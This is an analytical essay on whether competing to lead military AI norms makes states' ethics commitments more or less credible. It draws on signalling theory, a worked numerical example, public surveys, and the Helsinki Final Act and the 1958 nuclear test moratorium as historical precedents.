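# Does racing for norm leadership make AI ethics commitments more credible or less?

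## The claim that states must set AI norms before their rivals

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) not only in weapons but also to sort surveillance footage, predict when engines will need repair, plan supply routes and suggest options to commanders. Governments have been writing ethical rules for these uses for more than a decade, mostly as national policies and joint declarations without legal force. Officials who argue for such rules often say that a rival will set them if their own country does not.

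Racing to set AI norms before rivals could make a state's promises easier or harder to believe. A government that wants other countries to copy its rules has a motive to obey them where others can see, but if it made those promises to get ahead, it also has a motive to drop them once they slow the country down. This matters to anyone who relies on the promises, such as an ally deciding whether to connect its own forces to another country's AI systems.

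Both leading AI powers say they lead on responsibility. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the United States called its approach to military AI "the gold standard for the rest of the world". In April of that year, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) that China had always engaged in governing military AI "in a responsible manner". Yet neither country endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, as the Singapore research school RSIS noted in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States had already signaled something like this in its UN submission, where it also said that it would "resist efforts to create restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation".

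### Norms, leadership and commitments

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Political scientists usually start from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior" for actors with a given identity. Norms need not be moral, as E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* notes, drawing on the political scientist Audie Klotz. States can come to expect a common label on AI-generated images, or human authorisation for every air strike. Both expectations are norms, though only the second limits military action.

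Norm leadership means being the state whose version of a norm others adopt, and being recognised for it. Adoption and recognition usually occur together, but not always. A state can win praise for a proposal that nobody puts into practice, or spread its rules through the equipment it sells without being recognised for it.

A commitment is a public promise to do or not do something, whether or not it is legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by March 2025. The declaration is a commitment in this sense even though no court could enforce it.

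Competitive framing means presenting an ethical commitment as a way to get ahead of a rival. A government could give a different reason for the same promise. For example, a defence minister might promise to test every AI system before soldiers use it and explain this as a duty to civilians. If the minister adds that careful testing will win customers away from China, the minister is also framing the promise competitively.

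### The argument for moving first

The case for racing to set norms has four steps.

1. The rules for AI are still open.
2. Whoever writes the rules first fixes the terms for everyone who comes later.
3. A rival's rules would serve the rival's politics and the rival's companies.
4. A responsible state must therefore write the rules before its rival does.

Few people dispute that the rules for AI are still unsettled. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cited a Council of Europe inventory that listed 154 AI governance initiatives launched by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and another 166 by international organisations. No institution had taken charge of AI governance as a whole. Tallberg and colleagues expected the rules then taking shape to affect the balance of power and the distribution of economic value for years.

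*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument's remaining steps. Wong and Fedasiuk are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk formerly advised the State Department on China. They describe three routes by which early rules become global rules. The first is technical standards bodies, where Chinese authorities had filed 505 proposals, many of them about AI and the internet, according to a 2025 Chinese government count. The second is regional agreements, such as China's plan with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations for an AI safety network. The third, which they consider most important, is infrastructure. Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that already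 uses Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style regulation because that is easiest.

Wong and Fedasiuk's evidence that such rules would serve Beijing includes a Chinese security standard, TC260-003, which requires AI developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, they write, this keeps out material that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. Models from China's DeepSeek refuse to discuss the events of June 4, 1989, and their political slant remains even when researchers remove the basic filters and run the models on their own machines. If other countries copied the standard, Chinese products would comply from the start, while an American company would have to build a separate version, leave the market or censor its answers. Google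 faced this choice in China, which it entered in 2006 under a self-censoring arrangement and left in 2010.

This is good evidence about commercial AI and censorship, but it applies less well to military conduct. A technical standard spreads partly because buyers need equipment that works together, so early adoption can lead to more adoption. A norm of restraint doesn't spread this way, because an army loses no compatibility by ignoring another army's rule about who must approve a strike.

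The conclusion also assumes that the state moving first is "responsible", in the sense that it will follow its own rules when they become a burden. The other steps give no reason to think so, because they describe only the rival's rules and motives.

### Who has made the argument

An official American version of this claim appeared in 2021 in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the summary of the report's chapter on diplomacy, starts from the premise that the United States cannot counter "the global technology ambitions of authoritarian rivals" alone. The commission proposed a coalition of like-minded countries, and the first task on its list was to develop standards and norms "in support of democratic values". It also warned that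 democratic allies might lose their cohesion as a bloc able to shape global norms.

The commission saw the contest with China as one of values. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commission contrasted China's use of AI for "repression and surveillance" with a vision that "cherishes individual liberty". It wanted democratic norms so that democracies could "responsibly use AI tools for national security purposes", which shows that it expected norms to permit the use of military AI as well as to limit it.

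Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made this case in October 2024 when he presented a new presidential memorandum on AI to officers at the National Defense University. He warned that America's rivals would probably not hold themselves to the principles and values that bind the United States. China, he said, was building digital infrastructure that could enable surveillance and censorship abroad. He argued that the United States had to offer other countries something more attractive before they went "too far down an untrusted road", because turning back would be expensive. He listed international norms among the ways to do this, and counted the Political Declaration among the administration's achievements.

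Unlike most who make this argument, Sullivan tried to explain why a country in a race would behave well. He argued that the United States needed testing and standards to earn people's trust in its systems, and that it could not lead without that trust. He also argued that safety would help the armed forces adopt AI faster, since people are slow to use a system they doubt. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run at higher speeds.

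The Trump administration also wanted to win the race, but it expected the lead to come from market size, whereas Sullivan expected it to come from trust earned through responsible conduct. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which researchers at the Center for a New American Security annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration wrote that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, includes an item on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, the administration also uses the plan to criticize "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct in those bodies. Promises of restraint have very little role in this strategy.

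Writers outside government have argued with the same urgency about free expression. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) warned in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* that democracies must act now or risk letting others define the future of speech.

Wong and Fedasiuk criticize Washington's distaste for multilateral bodies. They want the United States to join and shape them, and to look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. They think this is worth doing even if China's engagement has been "more performative than substantive", because Beijing would still gain diplomatic and reputational rewards. They also concede that Americans have yet to agree on what they want other countries to do with AI, so they are arguing for leadership on norms before the content of those norms is settled.

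China officially rejects the race but still claims a leading role. In November 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a white paper on arms control that covers military AI in a chapter called "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". The government states there that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". China evidently shares the worry about living under a rival's rules, since it also objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules" drawn up by blocs of countries, which is how the American commission's coalition would probably look from Beijing. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a bid to be a "rule-shaper".

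### Three claims that travel together

People who make this argument tend to treat as one three claims that each need their own evidence: that first movers shape norms, that the norms they shape are better, and that the race makes first movers keep their commitments.

The claim that first movers shape norms has some merit, at least for technical standards, although Wong and Fedasiuk themselves report a debate over whether China's many proposals reflect skill or a push for volume. The American record on military norms is less encouraging. The Pentagon was the first defence ministry to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, but Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, called it "a missed opportunity" that Washington did not at first press other states to adopt similar policies. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, supports American leadership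 and thinks the later Political Declaration was a real step towards it. On this account, persuading other states to follow a policy does more to make it a norm than issuing it early.

Whether the first mover's norms are better depends on who moves first and what the rules contain. Someone who values free expression has good reason to prefer almost any democratic rulebook to TC260-003. But people can easily treat "better" as meaning "better for our companies". Wong and Fedasiuk grant that European Union rules are transparent and friendly, yet they cite them as a preview of the harm that Chinese-style regulation could do to American firms, and they count the European approach among those unfriendly to American interests. A leader can also write a norm that describes what it already does. The American submission to the UN came close to this when it presented existing Pentagon policy as the gold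 standard and opposed new requirements such as "meaningful human control". Such a norm may be sound, but its author can keep it with very little effort, so keeping it is weak evidence of commitment.

Whether anyone should believe a commitment framed as part of a race depends on the claim that the race makes the first mover keep its word, yet this claim has the least argument behind it. The number of states that endorse a declaration shows that its sponsor can attract followers, but it is no evidence that the sponsor obeys the declaration. Judging whether it does requires asking what exactly the government promised, what the promise required it to give up, whether outsiders could detect a breach, and what the government did when keeping the promise became inconvenient.

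Sullivan's two reasons at least address the claim. They hold as long as trust brings in partners and safety brings speed, which are both plausible in many cases. No commander wants a targeting system that fails at random, for example. But the reasons don't cover the harder case, in which a restriction keeps a reliable and useful weapon out of service while a rival deploys its own. Wong and Fedasiuk's point about performance counts against the claim. If China can gain the reputational rewards of leadership without much substance behind its proposals, then a government can get those rewards by making promises without keeping any.

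### The case against

Opponents of the argument can reply that a promise made to beat a rival lasts only as long as it helps to beat the rival. Suppose a government limits its use of AI to attract allies. If the allies sign up anyway, or if the rival fields something that the limit forbids, the government's original reason for adopting the limit becomes a reason to drop it. Even if the officials who made the promise were sincere, their successors can abandon it by citing the same national interest that led to it.

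*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal study of AI policy in the United States and China, argues more broadly that talk of an arms race is a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". It summarizes the attitude behind this talk as "win first, tidy up later". Tallberg and colleagues write more neutrally that states with less regulation might gain a competitive edge, and that others may then loosen their rules to keep up.

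A recent exchange shows how easily the race can be used to argue against restraint. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026) reports the exchange in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on a Reuters report. Two years earlier, Sullivan had used the same rivalry to argue for safeguards.

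The objection is strong, but rivalries between great powers can last for decades, and a promise that stays useful in one could last as long. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee (2026) that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. He still thought that the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent. Whether a government in that position keeps its limits depends on what it would lose by breaking them and whether anyone would notice.

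## How rivalry can strengthen or empty a promise

People can mean two things when they call a government's promise credible. Informative credibility is how much the promise reveals about what the government really intends. Binding credibility is how much the promise changes what the government does, whatever its intentions.

A promise can reveal a country's intentions without changing its behaviour, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a country with no interest in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, promises never to build any. Its neighbours learn something true about its plans, but the promise doesn't change what it does, because it would not have built the weapons anyway. Now suppose a country that badly wants such weapons makes the same promise, knowing that inspectors would catch it cheating and that its allies would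 then stop selling it arms. Its neighbours learn nothing about its wishes, but they are safer because the country now has a reason not to build the weapons.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar distinction when they ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries about very powerful AI. It could convince them that it does not want to threaten their survival, or it could ensure that it would have no incentive, or even no ability, to do so. The second is usually more valuable, since a government's wishes can change at the next election.

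### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. If a minister tells a foreign colleague in private that her country will use AI responsibly, the colleague learns very little, because an insincere minister would say the same. A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere party would find too burdensome to copy.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to signal their intentions credibly. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying up front, as a government does when it mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because those who would not follow through don't find the signal worth sending. He noted that real leaders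 do not always fit this logic.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

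| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Verifying AI systems year after year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: a sender who keeps the promise can offset the cost | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

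The strength of these signals depends on the circumstances. A public commitment to test AI models constrains a government only if voters, allies or somebody else would punish it for failing to test them. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that fear of punishment at home played a crucial part in any of them. A testing facility is a weak signal because a government that only wants its weapons to work would build one too.

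Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. He varied the cost of the threat (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale) and asked how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). With tied hands, the average answer was 4.45 at no cost, 4.18 at low cost and 4.91 at high cost. With sunk costs, the averages were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27. In both experiments the low-cost threat was no more believable than the no-cost one. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and the rise from 4.00 at no cost to 4.35 at high cost could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made even a low-cost threat more believable, with averages of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95.

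*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports an experiment in which tied hands and sunk costs shaped how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve. The same effect was also found among online volunteers judging imaginary countries, but they may not judge resolve as foreign ministry officials do.

A bigger difficulty is that these experiments deal with threats rather than promises of restraint. A state that means to fight loses little by mobilising early, because it will need the troops, but one that means to hold back usually has to give up something it might want later, such as secrecy about its weapons or the option of using them. So even a sincere government has a reason to prefer a promise of restraint that requires little sacrifice, and outsiders cannot safely conclude from such a promise that the government is lying.

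### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a race can change both kinds of credibility. Many states are deciding whether to sign a declaration that forbids some military use of AI. Forty percent are sincere, meaning they always sign and always keep their word. The others do whatever benefits them most. For them, norm leadership is worth *b*, and any state that signs gets a share in it. The forbidden conduct is worth *g*. A state that signs and then breaks its promise has probability *q* of being caught and losing 10, so its expected loss is 10*q*.

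An insincere state can therefore do one of three things:

- stay out and do as it likes, which pays *g*;
- sign and keep the promise, which pays *b*;
- sign and break the promise, which pays *b* + *g* − 10*q*.

| Case | *b* | *g* | *q* | Stay out | Sign and keep | Sign and break | Signers who keep their word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Little prestige, little watching | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | **3** | 1 | 2 | All |
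| B. A race for leadership | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 40% |
| C. Rivals also watch each other | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | **4** | 2 | All |
| D. Fear of falling behind | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | **6** | 4 | 5 | All |

In case A, only sincere states sign, so every signature indicates a real intent to comply. But signing achieves very little, because the states that sign already wanted to behave well.

In case B, the race makes leadership valuable, and the share of states that sign rises from 40 percent to 100 percent. No more states exercise restraint than before, though a diplomat counting signatures might call the result a triumph. A signature also no longer helps anyone tell which states are sincere.

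In case C, rivals watch each other closely enough to catch half of all breaches, and every state now signs and complies. Signing has changed what 60 percent of states do, so it has binding credibility. It has no informative credibility, because observers still can't infer a state's intent from its signature.

In case D, the states fear that a rival will get ahead, which doubles the value of the conduct the promise forbids. Insincere states then refuse to sign, as some governments did at the 2026 summit in Spain, though perhaps for other reasons. When they refuse, the other states at least learn whom to guard against.

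Keeping the promise beats breaking it when 10*q* is greater than *g*, whatever the value of *b*. The rewards of leadership can therefore persuade a state to sign, but they give it no reason to comply afterwards. This result assumes that a state keeps its prestige even after others catch it cheating. If it loses its prestige as well, breaking the promise in case B yields only slightly more than keeping it (4.2 against 4), so insincere states still cheat. Once leadership is worth more than 5, they stop. A race for leadership can therefore make promises binding, provided that others catch cheats reasonably often and withdraw their recognition when they do.

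Case D assumes that the fear arises before anyone signs, but it could also arise afterward. If the states have already signed under case C and *g* then rises from 3 to 6, keeping the promise is still worth 4 but breaking it is worth 5, so the insincere states break it. Such a promise could hold for years and then fail even though detection and punishment had not weakened.

Real governments don't divide neatly into two kinds, and few officials calculate like this. The quantities are also linked. A race that makes leadership more valuable will often make the forbidden weapon more tempting too, so a case can move from C to D without anyone intending it.

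### How rivals can hold each other to a promise

Rivalry can make a broken promise more likely to be detected, even when no inspectors check compliance. Allies often overlook each other's lapses to preserve good relations, but rivals have no such reason to hold back. A rival already watches its opponent with satellites and intelligence services, and it gains if it can show other countries that the opponent lied.

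Rivals are best able to expose each other's broken promises when a breach leaves traces. A missile test does, but a software update that lets a drone fire without human approval may leave nothing a satellite can photograph. Even when a rival finds evidence, it may keep quiet to protect its sources. Since rivals also make false accusations, other countries tend to wait for evidence they can check themselves.

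Critics can also use a government's own words against it, which political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. A government adopts a principle because it is useful, and its critics then quote the principle back at it until ignoring them becomes politically damaging. This can happen even if the government was insincere at the start.

The Helsinki Final Act is a well-known example. The leaders of 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, signed it on 1 August 1975. It was a political declaration with no legal force. The Soviet Union wanted it mainly because the signatories accepted Europe's postwar borders as inviolable. In exchange, it agreed to passages on human rights and contact between people across the Iron Curtain, which Soviet leaders apparently thought they could tolerate or ignore. Soviet newspapers printed the full text.

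In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of violations of the Final Act and sent it to the governments that had signed. The Czechoslovak dissidents behind Charter 77 invoked the Act the following January. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and at the first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, American diplomats raised individual cases.

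The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by five years of internal exile. By 1982 so few of the group's members were free that it disbanded. At that point the human rights promises seemed to have failed. The authorities began to release political prisoners in large numbers only in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had his own economic reasons for wanting better relations with the West. The Final Act gave reformers and foreign governments a standard that Moscow had already accepted, but it is hard to say how much of the change it caused.

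The entrapment was possible because the text contained passages that people could quote, the signatories had agreed to meet again and review them, and some critics were willing to go to prison. AI declarations can include quotable text and provide for review meetings. Such critics may be harder to find, because people must know how an army uses its software before they can object to it.

### How a race can empty a promise

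Hollowing out means keeping the words of a commitment while its content, enforcement or observance shrinks. It can begin before anyone has signed. A government that wants to be recognised as a leader needs followers, and each hesitant country wants to soften some clause. For example, "human approval for every strike" becomes "appropriate human involvement". Signers give up less under the softer wording, and breaches are harder to recognise because nobody can say where appropriate involvement ends. In the worked example, if vaguer wording cuts the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2, case C turns back into case B, and the edits that won the sponsor its signatures also remove the reason to comply.

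Vague texts can still be defended. States may accept a weak rule first and tighten it once they are used to it, and much of the Final Act was vague too. This defence is stronger when the states have agreed to meet again and specify what the words require.

Hypocrisy can also empty a promise, though it sometimes strengthens one. CSET warns that American signals about democratic AI, meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy, could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Critics use such charges to entrap a government into keeping its word, and a country that boasts about its ethics makes this easier. But the charges lose force if people come to expect every state to break its word, because a government that is caught can reply that its rival does the same, and it loses little. Suppose that in case C the penalty for exposure falls from 10 to 5. Breaking the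 promise is then worth 4.5 and keeping it is worth 4, so the insincere start to cheat even though their rivals watch them as closely as before.

A race can also make restraint seem like a greater disadvantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His examples include Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

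Abiri thinks the belief depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead in AI will last, but he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows companies down, but he finds that clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty. The third is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, but the same race spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

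If Abiri is right, governments overestimate *g*, and some of the promises they refuse or break would have required less sacrifice than they feared. But his argument is more convincing for commercial regulation than for military restraint. Like Sullivan's case for safety standards, it doesn't cover a ban on a weapon that works, and a lead of a few months might matter a great deal if a war started then. Abiri's evidence gives a government good reason to doubt claims that a safeguard will lose it the race, but it doesn't show that restraint always requires little sacrifice.

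### Would the public punish a broken promise?

A promise ties hands only if an audience cares whether it is kept. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested whether talk of a race changes what the public wants by surveying 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short news articles. One quoted an official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

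In the experiment reported in GovAI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the call to stay ahead of China changed people's views very little. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, a 27 percent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Respondents on average weakly supported both more military investment and more cooperation with China, and people who favoured one were hardly less likely to favour the other (correlation −0.05). The experiment may understate the effect of race talk, because even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was under way.

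*AI on the Battlefield*, a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition from other countries did not change their support for global limits on military AI. A public with these views might approve of a government signing an agreement and then excuse it for building the weapon, which is roughly the response an insincere state in case B would want.

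Other ways of describing the weapons also affect support. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which support for autonomous weapons was 41 percent when researchers presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 percent when they presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. The type of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support did not differ significantly between scenarios with a terrorist group and those with an aggressive state.

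Polls suggest that many people want their country to lead in AI and also want AI regulated. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at six or more out of ten. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries, on average, preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Their preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

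Opposition to fully autonomous weapons does not always extend to other military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. But people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support military AI in general, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

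Public support for a rule doesn't mean voters will punish a leader who breaks it. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the fear of such punishment can make assurances to other countries credible. But they doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Voters are therefore probably least likely to punish cheating when a race makes it most attractive.

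### What would make American restraint believable

Patell and Guest consider an extreme version of the problem, in which other governments fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against any rival indefinitely. Such an advantage may be impossible, but a government that believed the United States could gain one might attack first. How could the United States convince that government that it would not use its power to destroy other states?

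Two problems weaken ordinary signals here. Patell and Guest call one the power shift, in which a country becomes so much stronger that a penalty that hurts today may later mean little to it. The other is the type shift, in which the officials who made the promise leave office or change their minds. Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals under these conditions because an aggressive government would accept them too. It has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, and once it has the advantage it can do as it likes.

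Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they can penalize the breach itself. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's mathematical model, a promise works only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Aggressive and restrained governments then both make the promise and keep it, so the rival still cannot tell which it is facing. This is case C of the worked example with much higher stakes.

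Some of their proposals need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI system to behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, stop withholding details of the most secret AI weapons programmes from most of Congress, and require the president to consult Congress before using force. The wording of the consultation requirement would matter, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers in combat and be over in a day. A 2014 bill on consultation covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

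Their more drastic ideas include keeping large numbers of AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them, building weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked, and creating a mechanism that automatically disables important American assets after a first strike. They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Under that deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

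Verifying that a promise is being kept is a further obstacle. A rival would have to be convinced that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, in which rivals are unsure whether the advantage is possible or whether Washington would abuse it. Several modest measures together might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

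They present restraint as good for the United States because it lowers the risk of a war that would be damaging even if the country won. A competitive motive can therefore support a promise of restraint as well as undermine it. But the power shift also applies to less dramatic promises about military AI. A government may find it easy to forgo a weapon that does not yet work, but much harder once it does.

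### Four tests for a promise

Anyone who wants to know whether a promise has either kind of credibility can put four questions to it.

1. **What did its maker give up?** A promise to avoid something useless or impossible costs nothing, and neither does a promise to go on doing what the maker already does. The more valuable the forbidden conduct, the more the promise reveals about intent, as long as the maker expects to have to keep it.

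2. **Can others see a breach?** This depends on the wording as well as on satellites and inspectors, since nobody can detect the violation of a rule that has no clear limit. It also matters who is looking. A rival may see a breach that the public never hears about.

3. **What does breaking it cost?** The penalty may be lost votes, lost customers, sanctions or a rival's retaliation. It has to come from someone who is willing to impose it, and it has to remain large enough when the temptation grows.

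4. **Did conduct change, and did the change last?** A government that keeps its word for ten years may simply have had no reason to break it. The most useful evidence comes from a moment when keeping the promise became inconvenient, for example because a rival deployed the forbidden weapon, a war began or a new government took office. If the government held back then, the next thing to check is whether it could have gone ahead, since a country may also hold back because its weapon isn't ready.

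## Two halts to weapons testing: nuclear explosions in 1958 and anti-satellite missiles in 2022

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and the United States announced in April 2022 that it would stop testing missiles that destroy satellites. Both governments acted alone and without a treaty, asked other countries to follow, and hoped for credit for going first. Both already had working weapons, so they could have broken their promises at any time. What they did afterwards is therefore useful evidence of how firmly such promises hold.

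### A halt with an escape clause

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all exploded hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular across much of the world. An offer to stop testing could win support abroad even if nobody accepted it, as Western officials had noticed by 1954. A declassified American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, records a November 1954 suggestion on behalf of British foreign secretary Anthony Eden that the West could propose a moratorium "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". The State Department decided against it, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles persuaded the French premier, Pierre Mendès-France, not to propose one at the United Nations.

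Three years later, the Soviet premier's *Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower* (Bulganin, 1957) proposed that all three nuclear powers stop testing on 1 January 1958. Washington and London did not agree, and on 31 March the Soviet Union halted its own tests. A few days later Nikita Khrushchev, who had just replaced Bulganin, wrote to the American and British leaders and asked them to do the same. His reason, quoted in *End of Nuclear Tests*, a news report in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive Papers Past, was that testing would harm people's health irreparably. He added that if the other nuclear powers refused to stop, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test again.

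The timing made this escape clause important. According to a US government history held by ICAAD, the Soviet Union had finished its most extensive test series only days before the announcement, and the United States was about to begin a large, long-announced series in the Pacific. If everyone had stopped on 31 March, Soviet scientists would have had their latest results but American scientists would not. The Americans went ahead, which allowed Khrushchev to resume testing and blame them.

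Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, replied that Moscow had put its promise "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type". The State Department called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre. *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, in Papers Past, reported that American newspapers criticised their government for letting the Soviet Union take a "devastating propaganda lead". An editorial from the same weeks in Papers Past said the move was hard to answer because the West would seem unwilling to disarm if it refused to follow, and would seem to be giving in to Soviet demands if it followed. The writer expected the effect to be greatest in uncommitted countries and in Japan, Germany and Britain.

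These judgments come from Western officials and journalists, who had no access to Soviet files and had reasons to belittle the offer. Khrushchev may also have wanted a ban for its own sake. But the wording and timing support the critics. The promise required nothing of the Soviet Union in the months when it would have been analysing one test series and preparing the next, so it was very weak evidence of what Moscow would do once it had new bombs to test.

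### From propaganda to a moratorium

Eisenhower followed his rebuke by proposing that experts from both sides work out how to police a ban, and Khrushchev agreed after some hesitation. American officials had started looking into a ban before the Soviet announcement, so the Soviet halt didn't create their interest, though it did make delay more embarrassing. By 28 March, a working group under James Killian, the president's science adviser, had completed a study of whether other countries could monitor tests and what each superpower would lose by stopping, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

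The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and concluded that a detection system of about 170 land stations, supported by ships and aircraft, was technically feasible. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

All three nuclear powers then hurried to test before the negotiations opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by the start of October, about six months after its halt, and exploded its last bombs of the year after the talks had begun. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained about these late tests on 7 November but kept the American suspension in place for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped, and none of the three governments tested again for almost three years.

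This moratorium achieved far more than the Soviet announcement had, even though it had no treaty or inspectors behind it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing if it gave notice first, but he never resumed it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe the pressure on both his administration and John F. Kennedy's to end the moratorium. A likely reason they held out is that neither superpower wanted to be blamed for testing first. If so, a contest that began as propaganda produced real restraint for a time.

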